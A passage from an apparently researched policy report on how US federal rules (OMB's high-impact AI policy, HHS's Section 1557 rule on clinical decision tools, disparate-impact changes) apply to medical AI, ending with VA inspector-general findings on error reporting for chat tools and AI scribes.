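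Some of the old equity duties were also hard to carry out. A hospital with six relevant cases among women can't measure the AI's accuracy for women. And an agency that had to correct every disparity that "decreased equity" might have hesitated to use a tool that helped all its patients but some more than others, even though withholding it would leave everyone worse off.

#### The case that it leaves gaps unmeasured

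These are better arguments against requiring agencies to eliminate every gap than against requiring them to look for gaps. Suppose VA tests software on 1,000 veterans with a disease, 940 men and 60 women. The software finds 88 percent of the cases in men and 70 percent of those in women. Its overall sensitivity is 87 percent, only about one point lower than if it worked as well for women as for men, so someone who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect an 18-point gap. VA would already have the data to find the gap, and even with only 60 women, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

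An agency that takes M-25-21 seriously may compare the software's performance across groups anyway, because it is hard to monitor for discrimination otherwise. But the memorandum ties the duty to possible violations of law. If the software does worse for women only because its developer had few images of women, an official could conclude in good faith that no law was at issue and never request the figures.

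### Whether a reviewed tool can escape the category

The fullest official argument that human review can keep AI out of the high-impact category concerns hiring, not medicine. It appears in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), an August 27 memorandum from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. OPM consulted OMB on the memorandum. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it was a response to agencies that OPM considered "overly cautious" about the label.

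OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. But it argues that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for it. For example, AI might summarize a job application and check it against the requirements. If an official then reads the application and bases the decision on it, OPM would generally not treat the AI as high-impact.

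A hospital could make the same argument about a radiologist who reads the whole scan, looks at each area the AI has marked and signs a report that describes what she sees. If she recommends a biopsy, she does so because of the tumor on the image, not because the AI marked it.

This is a reasonable argument for some decisions, but OPM attaches conditions that many clinical tools would have difficulty meeting. The official must be someone who "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves." Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI because clinicians would not reach the same result without it. When VA hospitals got colonoscopy software, doctors found at least one growth in about one more patient out of every 20. A doctor can judge a growth for herself once the software marks it, but in those extra cases she would probably have missed it on the unmarked video.

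OPM also looks at what officials do in practice. If they approve the AI's outputs without reviewing the evidence, the use is still high-impact. A hospital that relied on OPM's reasoning would need evidence that its clinicians review the scans. The best evidence would be a record of what they found before seeing the AI's output, which few hospitals keep.

The argument is weakest for patients whom the AI does not flag. REACH VET, for example, does not ask clinicians to review scores outside the top 0.1 percent. For a veteran just below the cutoff, the score seems to be the principal basis for leaving him off the list. The same is true of a patient who is sent home on the basis of an autonomous eye-screening tool's result.

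#### What the text supports

Parts of OMB's memorandum count against a broad exemption for reviewed tools. The definition of high-impact AI refers to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. A clinician's examination and an AI's risk score could both qualify. OMB's definition of AI risks also includes cases in which AI "merely informs" a decision and cases in which the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. That definition covers risk in general and does not determine which uses are high-impact, but it would be odd to recognize those risks and then exempt every tool that creates them.

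The list of uses presumed to be high-impact is also ambiguous. OPM takes the more natural reading, that an agency must treat a use in a listed category as high-impact unless it determines otherwise. But the list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency might argue that a tool whose output a person reviews was never on the list and needs no written determination. That reading would leave the written determination with almost no purpose, because the determination exists for uses on the list that turn out not to meet the definition.

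Read as a whole, the policy allows an exemption when the AI contributes little to a decision, but not merely because a clinician makes the final decision. Software that checks whether a scan's paperwork is complete could qualify, but if software changes which patients get a diagnosis, it should usually count as high-impact, however carefully a clinician reviews it.

Agencies have not always read the policy this way. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had no special status in 2024 became high-impact, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

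Agencies have room to interpret which AI uses count as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact,'* HHS presumed 13 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. One extracts facts from notices about children separated from their parents at the border. HHS classed it as safety-impacting in 2024 but now reasons that it only pulls out key data and is not a principal basis for decisions. Government Executive reports that VA lists a tool called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, although it too condenses records for a person who then decides what to do.

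Anex-Ries told FedScoop that HHS's explanations were only two sentences long, which makes it hard to tell whether HHS read the definition faithfully or opportunistically. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop that this question would be easier to answer. However, it would also cover a lot of minor software, such as a tool that sorts a patient's old test results by date.

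### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

Brookings found that, before the deadline, more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

VA then did most of what OMB had asked, at least on paper. FedScoop reported in April that VA had posted a revised inventory with nine compliance fields filled in for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools for colonoscopies and breast exams. VA also moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage. These withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect, though VA may have had other reasons for them. In its 2025 strategy, VA had set a goal of bringing every high-impact use into compliance and planned regional bodies to oversee the ones in health care.

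A completed field in the inventory doesn't show how good the testing was. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their test results, so a veteran who looks up a tool may not learn how accurate it is for people like her. The colonoscopy software is unusual because VA researchers have published its results by sex, race and rural residence.

Two other agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Either agency may have been correcting an earlier mistake, but the timing raises the suspicion that it wanted to avoid the requirements.

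HHS had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April, and did not respond to its questions. It is unclear whether HHS has posted one since. In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS promised that its divisions, which include the Indian Health Service and the agency that runs Medicare, would apply the practices by the deadline or stop using the tools. At the time, it still planned to write its procedure for waivers.

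The missing update may matter less than HHS's classifications. The department listed only two high-impact uses, one to verify the identity of adults who want to care for unaccompanied migrant children and one to check eligibility at the Medicare agency. It described both as not yet deployed, although it also wrote in the second entry that a contractor began using the tool in 2024. The deadline required very little of HHS if it classified all its other tools correctly, but any high-impact tools it misclassified would lack the safeguards even after a complete update on the two listed uses.

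Outsiders can't make even this rough check for military hospitals. OMB exempts the Defense Department from listing its individual uses of AI. The department must still follow the seven practices, except where the AI is part of a national security system, so software that reads a soldier's chest X-ray would normally need the same testing and monitoring as software that reads a veteran's. The department also has to publish summaries of any waivers, and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, as far as law and policy allow. But the public has no inventory to compare those summaries with.

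## Nondiscrimination law for clinical decision tools

A private hospital that treats Medicare patients falls outside OMB's policy on high-impact AI, but federal civil-rights law applies to it. The main statute is Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money or that federal agencies run.

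HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies the ban on discrimination to the tools clinicians use, in a provision cited as 45 CFR 92.210. The provision requires hospitals to look for tools that use traits such as race or age as inputs. Much of the software that works less well for some patients has no such inputs, so a hospital can meet the provision's specific requirements without measuring whether its tools are less accurate for some patients than for others.

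### Who has to comply

The statute covers any health program that an executive agency administers, including those of VA and the Defense Department. HHS's rule is narrower, covering health programs that HHS funds or runs and the insurance marketplaces created under the Affordable Care Act (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024).

| Where the patient gets care | Section 1557 | HHS's rule on tools |
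|---|---|---|
| Private hospital or doctor paid by Medicare or Medicaid | Applies | Applies |
| Indian Health Service hospital | Applies | Applies |
| Tribal clinic with HHS funding | Applies, with any limits decided case by case | Applies, with any limits decided case by case |
| VA or military hospital | Applies | Does not apply |
| Civilian hospital treating a veteran or a TRICARE patient | Applies if it takes federal funds | Applies if it takes HHS funds |

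Some commenters asked HHS to exempt tribally run facilities. HHS declined, but said that when it receives individual complaints, it would consider any limits on how the law applies. A clinic can still restrict its services to members of federally recognized tribes, because the law treats membership as a political status rather than a race.

HHS also wrote that it can't regulate other agencies, which are responsible for enforcing Section 1557 in their own programs. VA therefore must not discriminate through a clinical tool, but HHS's rule doesn't require it to look for tools that might discriminate. OMB's policy requires VA to consider civil rights in its impact assessments, but only for AI. The rule and the policy therefore probably don't require VA hospitals to review a simple equation that adjusts for race, though VA could require this itself.

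A veteran may gain the rule's protection by getting care outside the VA system. A civilian hospital that takes Medicare has to follow the rule in all its operations, including when it treats patients whose bills VA or TRICARE pays.

### What the rule covers and requires

A patient care decision support tool is any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or doctor uses to support clinical decisions. The term covers paper flowcharts, AI that reads X-rays, and software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It also covers tools that work without a clinician.

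The provision does not cover tools for billing, staffing and scheduling when they are unrelated to clinical decisions. This exclusion could affect access to care. HHS noted research suggesting that scheduling software can lead to rushed, inadequate care for poorer patients, and asked the public whether it should extend the rule. It does not appear to have proposed an extension since.

The provision has three parts. The first, in force since July 2024, bans discrimination through the use of these tools. The second requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. The third requires it to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. The second and third parts took effect on May 1, 2025.

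An AI that reads chest X-rays typically receives only the image, so the duties to identify it and reduce its risks don't apply, even if it misses disease more often in women. The duties do apply to a risk score that uses age, even if it works equally well for everyone. A score based on predicted spending could rank Black patients below equally sick White patients without using race.

The general ban might still apply to the X-ray software or the spending score. HHS told hospitals to be careful with tools known to use indirect measures of a protected trait, and to seek more information if they should know that a tool could discriminate. But a difference in accuracy between groups is not necessarily unlawful. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) describe it as unsettled whether the ban covers tools that do not use protected traits as inputs.

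### How HHS judges a hospital's efforts

HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and can start reviews of its own. To judge whether a hospital made reasonable efforts to identify its tools, it may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customized it
- whether the developer had told the hospital about protected inputs or possible discrimination
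- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers, reading medical journals or reviewing complaints

A large hospital with its own IT department therefore has to do more than a rural practice with two doctors. Neither has to obtain the data that developers used to train the tools.

HHS expected ONC's model cards to help hospitals see whether a tool relied on race, sex or other protected traits. ONC is ending the model card requirement, so hospitals will lose a convenient way to find these inputs, though they must still look for them. A hospital that never receives the information may also find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

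The rule doesn't prescribe how to reduce the risk, and HHS declined to require the written policies, staff training and monitoring it suggests. It also declined to impose strict liability, which would make a hospital responsible for a discriminatory result however careful it had been. HHS will scrutinize the use of race as an input more closely than the use of age, which more often has a sound medical purpose.

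HHS warned that clinicians can cause discrimination when they substitute a tool for their own judgment. When investigating a complaint, it will also consider whether the hospital pressured clinicians to follow a tool against their judgment. Human review is therefore relevant to whether a hospital complied with the rule, but a clinician's signature on the result does not excuse the hospital.

### A kidney formula that adjusts for race

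Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. Some older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same creatinine level, because studies had associated being Black with higher creatinine. HHS cites this adjustment as an example of a discriminatory assumption, since a Black patient's kidneys must deteriorate further before she qualifies for the same care.

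Suppose a formula raises Black patients' estimates of kidney function by 16 percent, and a hospital refers patients for a possible transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black woman whose estimate would be 20 without the adjustment has an adjusted estimate of 23.2, so the hospital doesn't refer her. She qualifies only when her unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. If that estimate drops by 2 points a year, she waits about 17 months longer than a White woman with the same test results.

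To comply with the rule, the hospital would first find out which formula its laboratory uses and whether any calculators in its patient records use a different one. The formula belongs on the hospital's list because race is an explicit input. The hospital could then switch to the revised formula, which does not adjust for race. HHS names this switch as one way to comply.

The revised formula still uses age and sex, so it would stay on the list. HHS says a hospital can justify age as an input by showing that it has a clinical purpose and does not lead to discrimination. A hospital should be able to justify sex in the same way.

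Switching formulas helps future patients but doesn't restore the 17 months. The hospital should also recalculate past results to find patients it would have referred sooner. HHS's rule cites a precedent in which the national transplant network approved a change to waiting times for candidates affected by the race-based calculation. HHS can also order remedies for former patients if it finds that a hospital discriminated.

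Removing race from a kidney function formula can also harm patients. If Black patients in a hospital do have higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function, the new formula may underestimate kidney function in some of them, and a doctor might then give them too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. Luan and colleagues cite a 2023 evidence review by Tipton and colleagues, which found that omitting race can make a tool more equal in one respect while worsening health outcomes more broadly. A hospital that changes its formula should therefore check drug doses as well as transplant referrals.

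HHS also lists tools that measure lung function among those that may discriminate by race. If a formula sets a lower "normal" lung capacity for Black patients, a Black man whose capacity is 20 percent below the general standard might appear healthy, and his doctor might not look for disease. The hospital would follow the same steps as for the kidney formula.

### Enforcement in 2026

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). HHS's June 2026 Federal Register notice does not list the provision on clinical tools among those affected, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS's civil-rights director promised at the time to keep enforcing civil-rights laws "robustly."

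However, there is little evidence of enforcement against clinical tools. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had taken several compliance resources offline and was reorganizing, which left its intentions unclear. Since then, HHS does not appear to have announced any case under the tools provision or any proposal to repeal it.

The closest precedent involves no AI and dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when HHS investigated state guidelines for rationing scarce hospital care. Some of these guidelines put older or disabled people at a disadvantage, and six states revised theirs. HHS now counts such guidelines as clinical tools, so it has shown that it can get a flawed tool changed without cutting off funding, its strongest sanction.

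Patients can sue under Section 1557 without waiting for HHS to act, a right the Supreme Court has recognized. But the rule doesn't require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use. If software misses a disease on a woman's X-ray, she may not know that the hospital used software, let alone that it works better for men.

### Unequal outcomes without intent

Civil-rights lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, or harming one group more through a policy that looks neutral. Most performance gaps in AI raise the issue of disparate impact, since developers rarely intend their software to miss disease in Black patients.

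Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) amended its regulations implementing Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations, effective immediately. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

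HHS removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations without first asking for public comment, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. With the provisions gone as well, they have almost no recourse under that law for unequal effects by race.

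HHS's decision to end disparate-impact liability under Title VI does not amend Section 1557, but it probably weakens some claims under it. Section 1557 uses the enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and three other civil-rights laws, so a court might limit race claims in the same way. Claims about sex, age or disability rest on the other three laws, under which HHS has not ended disparate-impact liability. However, the executive order directs agencies to give all disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

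The race-adjusted kidney formula is still vulnerable to legal challenge because it explicitly treats patients differently by race. The X-ray software is much less vulnerable. If it misses disease more often in Black patients than in White patients, and nobody intended the difference, a Black patient may have no effective claim.

HHS argues that disparate-impact rules pushed institutions to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. This concern has some merit in medicine. A hospital could equalize the software's sensitivity across races by using a lower threshold for Black patients, but a White patient with the same score as a flagged Black patient might then allege disparate treatment. Better images or more training data would avoid that problem, but hospitals have less reason to demand either from developers if the law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

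### Whether liability could backfire

Since HHS proposed the tools provision in 2022, some legal scholars have warned that it could discourage clinicians from using helpful software. Luan and colleagues model this concern mathematically. In their model, a developer chooses how accurate its AI is for each of two patient groups, and a doctor decides when to use it. Improving accuracy costs the developer more for the disadvantaged group.

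In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. If she follows the AI's advice for a disadvantaged patient and the advice is wrong, she may be liable. She faces no such penalty for errors with other patients or for errors she makes without the AI.

In a simple version, the right treatment is worth 100 points to the patient, and using the AI subtracts 10. The AI is right for 90 percent of patients in group A and 80 percent in group B. The doctor's confidence in her own first choice is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

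| | Group A | Group B, no liability | Group B, with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of using the AI, including expected liability | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor uses the AI if her confidence is below | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Share of patients for whom she uses it | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Without liability, a doctor who is 65 percent sure about a group B patient uses the AI because it raises the chance of the right treatment by 15 percentage points, worth 15 points, at a cost of 10. Suppose she then faces liability that she weighs at 50 points whenever the AI misleads her about a group B patient. This happens 20 percent of the time, so her expected cost rises from 10 points to 20, and she stops using the AI for this patient. The patient loses 5 points of expected benefit as a result.

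The developer also loses fees when doctors use its product less, so higher liability gives it a reason to improve the AI for group B. In the full model, this improvement can eventually outweigh the doctor's caution, so use for group B first falls and then rises as liability increases. At high enough liability, the developer makes the AI equally accurate for both groups.

In the model, the turning point comes when the AI reaches 75 percent accuracy for the disadvantaged group. If the developer had already chosen 80 percent as its most profitable accuracy, its response would outweigh the doctor's caution from the start, and use for group B would rise. The exact figure depends on the simple cost and confidence curves that Luan and colleagues chose, so it is weak evidence about real hospitals. Still, the result suggests that backfiring is most likely with weak tools, or before developers can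 release a better version.

Luan and colleagues also consider a law requiring AI to be equally accurate for both groups, which the HHS rule does not require. In some versions of their model, this law harms both groups. The developer lowers accuracy for the advantaged group more than it raises accuracy for the disadvantaged group, while payments for using the AI encourage doctors to use it even when it adds little. Without the law, liability could sometimes help by discouraging this overuse.

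#### The assumptions

The doctor in the model knows how accurate the AI is for each group, but real doctors seldom know this because the FDA's public summaries rarely give results by group. The model's doctor also follows the AI whenever she consults it, whereas the physicians who used CORA rejected some of its correct answers.

Liability is stricter in the model than under the rule. Under the rule, a hospital that made reasonable efforts might owe nothing for an AI's mistake, and the claim would often be against the hospital instead of the doctor. The model also leaves out malpractice, so a doctor faces no liability for a mistake she made because she didn't use the AI. A hospital that openly reserved its AI for White patients would commit disparate treatment, so Luan and colleagues expect the effect mainly in decisions that are hard to audit, such as how readily a doctor consults the AI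 when she is unsure.

The argument is plausible for an optional tool, such as a chatbot that a doctor opens when she wants a second opinion. It is less convincing for software that marks every X-ray automatically, because the doctor can't easily turn it off for one group. A hospital worried about liability might decline to buy such software at all, which would affect all its patients.

#### How to test it

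Researchers could compare how often doctors used AI for each patient group before and after the duties took effect in May 2025. They would need records of each time a doctor consulted the tool, and they would need to compare patients whose cases were equally uncertain. If the model is right, use should have fallen most for groups for whom doctors knew the tool was less accurate, and hardly at all for tools with no known gap in accuracy between groups.

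VA hospitals could be a comparison group, since HHS's rule does not bind them, though their patients and software differ from those of private hospitals. Researchers would also have to track new versions of each tool to see whether developers improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group. If researchers found no change in how doctors used the tools, it might only mean that doctors never expected HHS to enforce the rule.

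An experiment could separate the effect of liability from doctors' expectations about enforcement. Researchers could give doctors the same cases and AI, tell all of them how accurate it is for each group, and warn a random half that they could be liable for following its errors in one group. They could then measure whether the warned doctors consulted the AI less for that group, and whether they made more mistakes as a result.

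## How errors are reported and traced in veterans' hospitals

HHS's rule on clinical tools doesn't bind VA hospitals, so veterans depend mostly on VA to notice when an AI makes mistakes and whether it makes more for some patients than for others. When VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began a review in October 2025, VA had no system for doing this with the general-purpose chat tools it gives its staff.

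The inspectors were concerned enough to warn VHA's leaders before finishing their review. They published a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in January and their full findings, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June.

### How a chat tool's text gets into a patient's record

VA staff may enter patient information into two chat tools, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor might paste in the transcript of an appointment or a year of another clinic's notes, and add a prompt such as "write a progress note." She can then copy the answer into the patient's record or use it when deciding on treatment.

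VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site, but VA can't tell how many of them use it for patient care. The best evidence comes from an app that two VHA employees built so that colleagues could share prompts. VA OIG found 135 prompts there and classed 79 (59 percent) as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, and some prompts may have far more users than others, so the clinical share of all use could be much higher or lower.

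VA does not vet these prompts or test what they produce, though their wording can affect how often a tool invents or omits something. It offers general training and tips, which staff are free to ignore. The inspectors cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues that found a hallucination (invented content) rate of 1.5 percent in AI-written clinical documentation. Reviewers considered 44 percent of the hallucinations major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major.

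If the 1.5 percent is a share of sentences, 100 notes of 20 sentences each would contain about 30 invented statements, 13 of them major. Newer models probably do better. But when a doctor writes her own prompt, neither she nor VA knows its error rate.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other documents for their review. They used standardized prompts that had already been evaluated and peer-reviewed, and compared the output with the original documents. A hospital could test its ten most popular note-writing prompts the same way without taking the tools away from anyone.

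### Why VA treated two kinds of note-writing differently

VA classified Ambient AI Scribe, its purpose-built note-writing tool, as high-impact, so the tool has to meet OMB's seven minimum practices. VA did not classify VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, although a doctor can paste a transcript into either one and get a similar note.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat, during OIG's review |
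|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before clinical use | Required | Not required |
| Check before the note enters the record | Clinician must review and approve it | Responsibility of the individual user |
| Central monitoring for errors | Required | None |

VA's AI leaders told VA OIG inspectors that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and that users were responsible for the results. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool turns its sources into new text, such as a draft note of a patient's visit.

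The leaders' comparison works reasonably well for a doctor who asks which drugs interact with warfarin and then checks the answer, but not for one who asks for a summary of 200 pages of records to avoid reading them. Even as references, the tools were limited during the review because neither could search the web, so their medical knowledge was not current. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web.

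VA's leaders also thought they were following White House policy. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." OMB's 2025 memorandum does tell agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation, and VA leaders have told Congress of a policy to "aggressively deploy" AI, according to U.S. Medicine. The inspectors accepted that the leader's view was consistent with that part of the memorandum, but replied that it also requires safeguards proportionate to the expected risks, and that VA had not acknowledged how its staff were using the tools.

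VA's position has some merit. VA (2025) estimated in its AI strategy that the VA GPT pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25. A rule that kept clinicians from using the tool for months would deprive them of those savings. But many safeguards would take little time by comparison. If extra training and error reporting took each user four hours a year, the user would still save 116 of the 120 hours.

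The larger problem with leaving review to individual users is that each sees only her own cases. Suppose a popular prompt drops a patient's drug allergy from one note in 500. A doctor who writes 500 notes a year with it would get about one such error a year. If she noticed it, she would probably fix the note and forget about it. If 1,000 doctors used the prompt at the same rate, there would be about 1,000 such errors a year, but nobody would be able to connect them.

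It is unclear how VA decided not to label its chat tools high-impact. Its inventory has a category for uses presumed to be high-impact but then determined not to be, and VA put none of its AI there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. VA may have regarded the chat tools as office software that the presumption never covered. However, OMB's policy applies to uses of AI, not to products, so VA could have classed writing clinical notes with VA GPT as high-impact and still let staff write emails with it. If that clinical use meets the definition, VA should have had the safeguards in place by the April 2026 deadline or stopped the use. OIG did not reach that conclusion.

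### A reporting system without a category for AI

Staff in VA hospitals can report medical errors and close calls, in which a mistake nearly harms a patient, through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system. VHA shares this system with the Defense Health Agency. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety uses such reports to look for recurring problems.

The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

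A lack of reports naming AI would be weak evidence that it rarely contributed to mistakes, because staff might not have recorded its role. The reporting form had no AI category. The patient safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes but had not received a decision. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient and never identify the AI's role. VA also had no way to identify AI-written records, so a nurse who found a false statement in a note might assume that a colleague had made an ordinary mistake.

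Some staff also hesitate to report anything. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the patient-safety organization ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its safety concerns for 2026 and warned that a culture of blame can discourage reporting.

Suppose AI errors contribute to 1,000 injuries and close calls in a year. If staff report one in ten, recognize the AI's part in one in 20 of those reports, and mention it in one in five of the cases they recognize, an average of one report a year would mention AI. In more than a third of years, a search of the reports would find none that did.

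The search is equally poor evidence that AI has hurt anyone, and the inspectors described no injured patients. Clinicians may be catching most of the serious errors. If a chat tool had caused several obvious cases of serious harm, someone would probably have mentioned them, but errors that delay a diagnosis by a few months are much easier to miss.

The search also came too early to cover most of the AI scribe's use. The inspectors finished collecting evidence on February 4, 2026, when only a few hospitals were using the scribe. VA later announced that by June it had given the scribe to all its primary care providers. Chuck Ritter of Abridge, one of the scribe's suppliers, said that use of his company's version grew from almost none in January and February to about 400,000 visits by late June (Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*,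 a sponsored article).

VA does better at reporting hazards it has tracked for longer. For example, its patient safety center requires staff in VA nursing homes to document falls in a standard way, according to VA's health economics center (HERC, 2026). No such requirement existed for errors in AI-written text. In WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*, Inspector General Cheryl Mason described each medical professional as "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report these errors. VA's Maryland hospitals did not answer when the station asked whether clinicians must independently verify AI text before it enters a record.

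Part of the explanation is organizational. VA's AI leaders had not consulted the patient safety center before giving clinicians the chat tools. The center's AI lead reported that there had been only one meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office and that further attempts to make contact had failed. The National AI Institute, which coordinated VHA's work on AI, had three employees. VA OIG learned from interviews that the institute collaborated informally with the chief AI officer's team.

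### Errors in the AI scribe's drafts

The scribe has more safeguards because of its high-impact status, but clinicians still have many errors to catch. In a VHA study by Reddy and colleagues, published in April 2026, 11 AI scribes and three people wrote notes on five simulated appointments. The AI notes scored lower on all ten quality measures, Federal Practitioner reports. The largest gap was in a back pain case, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

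Reddy and colleagues did not test notes that a clinician had edited, which are the ones that enter the record. They also could not publish results for individual products, so the scribes VA bought may be better than average. The people writing notes were not in a busy clinic, where a tired doctor might do worse. Results were more favorable in real appointments at UC Davis Health, where Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, found that more than 80 percent of AI-written notes had no significant errors, though a small number had errors that risked serious harm if nobody corrected them.

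Even careful review would leave many errors at VA's scale. If 10 percent of the drafts from 400,000 visits had a significant error and clinicians fixed nine out of ten, 4,000 faulty notes would remain. Most would probably omit information rather than invent it. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who was not part of the VHA study, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common error.

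VA has two ways of finding these errors, according to Ritter. Clinicians can rate or comment on a note as they work, and a national VA team audits a sample of notes. VA had far less than this for the chat tools. But clinicians can only flag errors they notice, and Ritter did not give the size of the audit or its error rate. VA's press secretary told Military Times that it continuously monitors all its deployed high-impact AI (*VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (2026)). However, the public inventory doesn't give VA's reasons for retiring particular tools, which might include errors.

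Tracing an error is harder still. VA usually deletes the AI scribe's audio within 30 days, officials told ABC15 (*VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic*). If a veteran mentions chest pain on March 1, the draft note omits it and he has a heart attack on April 20, the recording will usually be gone. Deleting the audio is reasonable because patients tell their doctors things they would not want kept as recordings. VA could keep the AI's original draft with the signed note, which would show what the clinician changed but not what the draft had left out. To count omissions, auditors have to listen to a sample of appointments before the audio is deleted.

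More than the AI scribe's notes may soon need checking. Abridge's version, available at more than 75 VA medical centers, can also suggest follow-up care and orders, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. Pennic's *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (2026) reports that Abridge won a place on a $775.7 million VA contract for AI scribes in September 2026.

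### VA's response

The January memorandum had some effect. VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI in VHA. The center planned to define what counts as an AI safety error, teach staff to report them, and work with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next update of the reporting system.

In June, VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA. VA set a target date of April 2027 for all three.

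| Recommendation | VA's answer | What VA promised |
|---|---|---|
| Define permissible clinical uses of the chat tools, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance on clinical use, technical controls, and penalties for inappropriate use |
| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools | Agreed | Guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training |
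| Add AI risks to existing patient safety programs and train staff to report AI errors | Agreed | Educational material and an updated reporting system |

VA promised more on the second recommendation than OIG asked for. OIG wanted VA to evaluate whether the safeguards should apply, while VA said it would write guidance to ensure that the chat tools are tested and monitored when staff use them in clinical work. If it does, the high-impact label will matter much less. VA also promised "transparency mechanisms," which could mean a label on AI-written notes or something much weaker.

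In early July 2026, only a month after the report, OIG still listed all three recommendations as open. By then VA had added safety information from the center to the support materials for upcoming AI releases. It does not appear to have announced the new reporting category or the guidance since. April 2027 is 15 months after the first warning, and clinicians can keep using the chat tools in the meantime.

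Under Secretary John Bartrum, who signed VA's response, has also left. His resignation took effect July 6, according to Military Times' *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (2026). John Figueroa became acting head of VHA within days and told staff in an email that adopting technologies such as AI Scribe remained a priority (FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*). A working group is writing the guidance, so the change in leadership will not necessarily delay it.

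### Detecting errors that affect one group more than others

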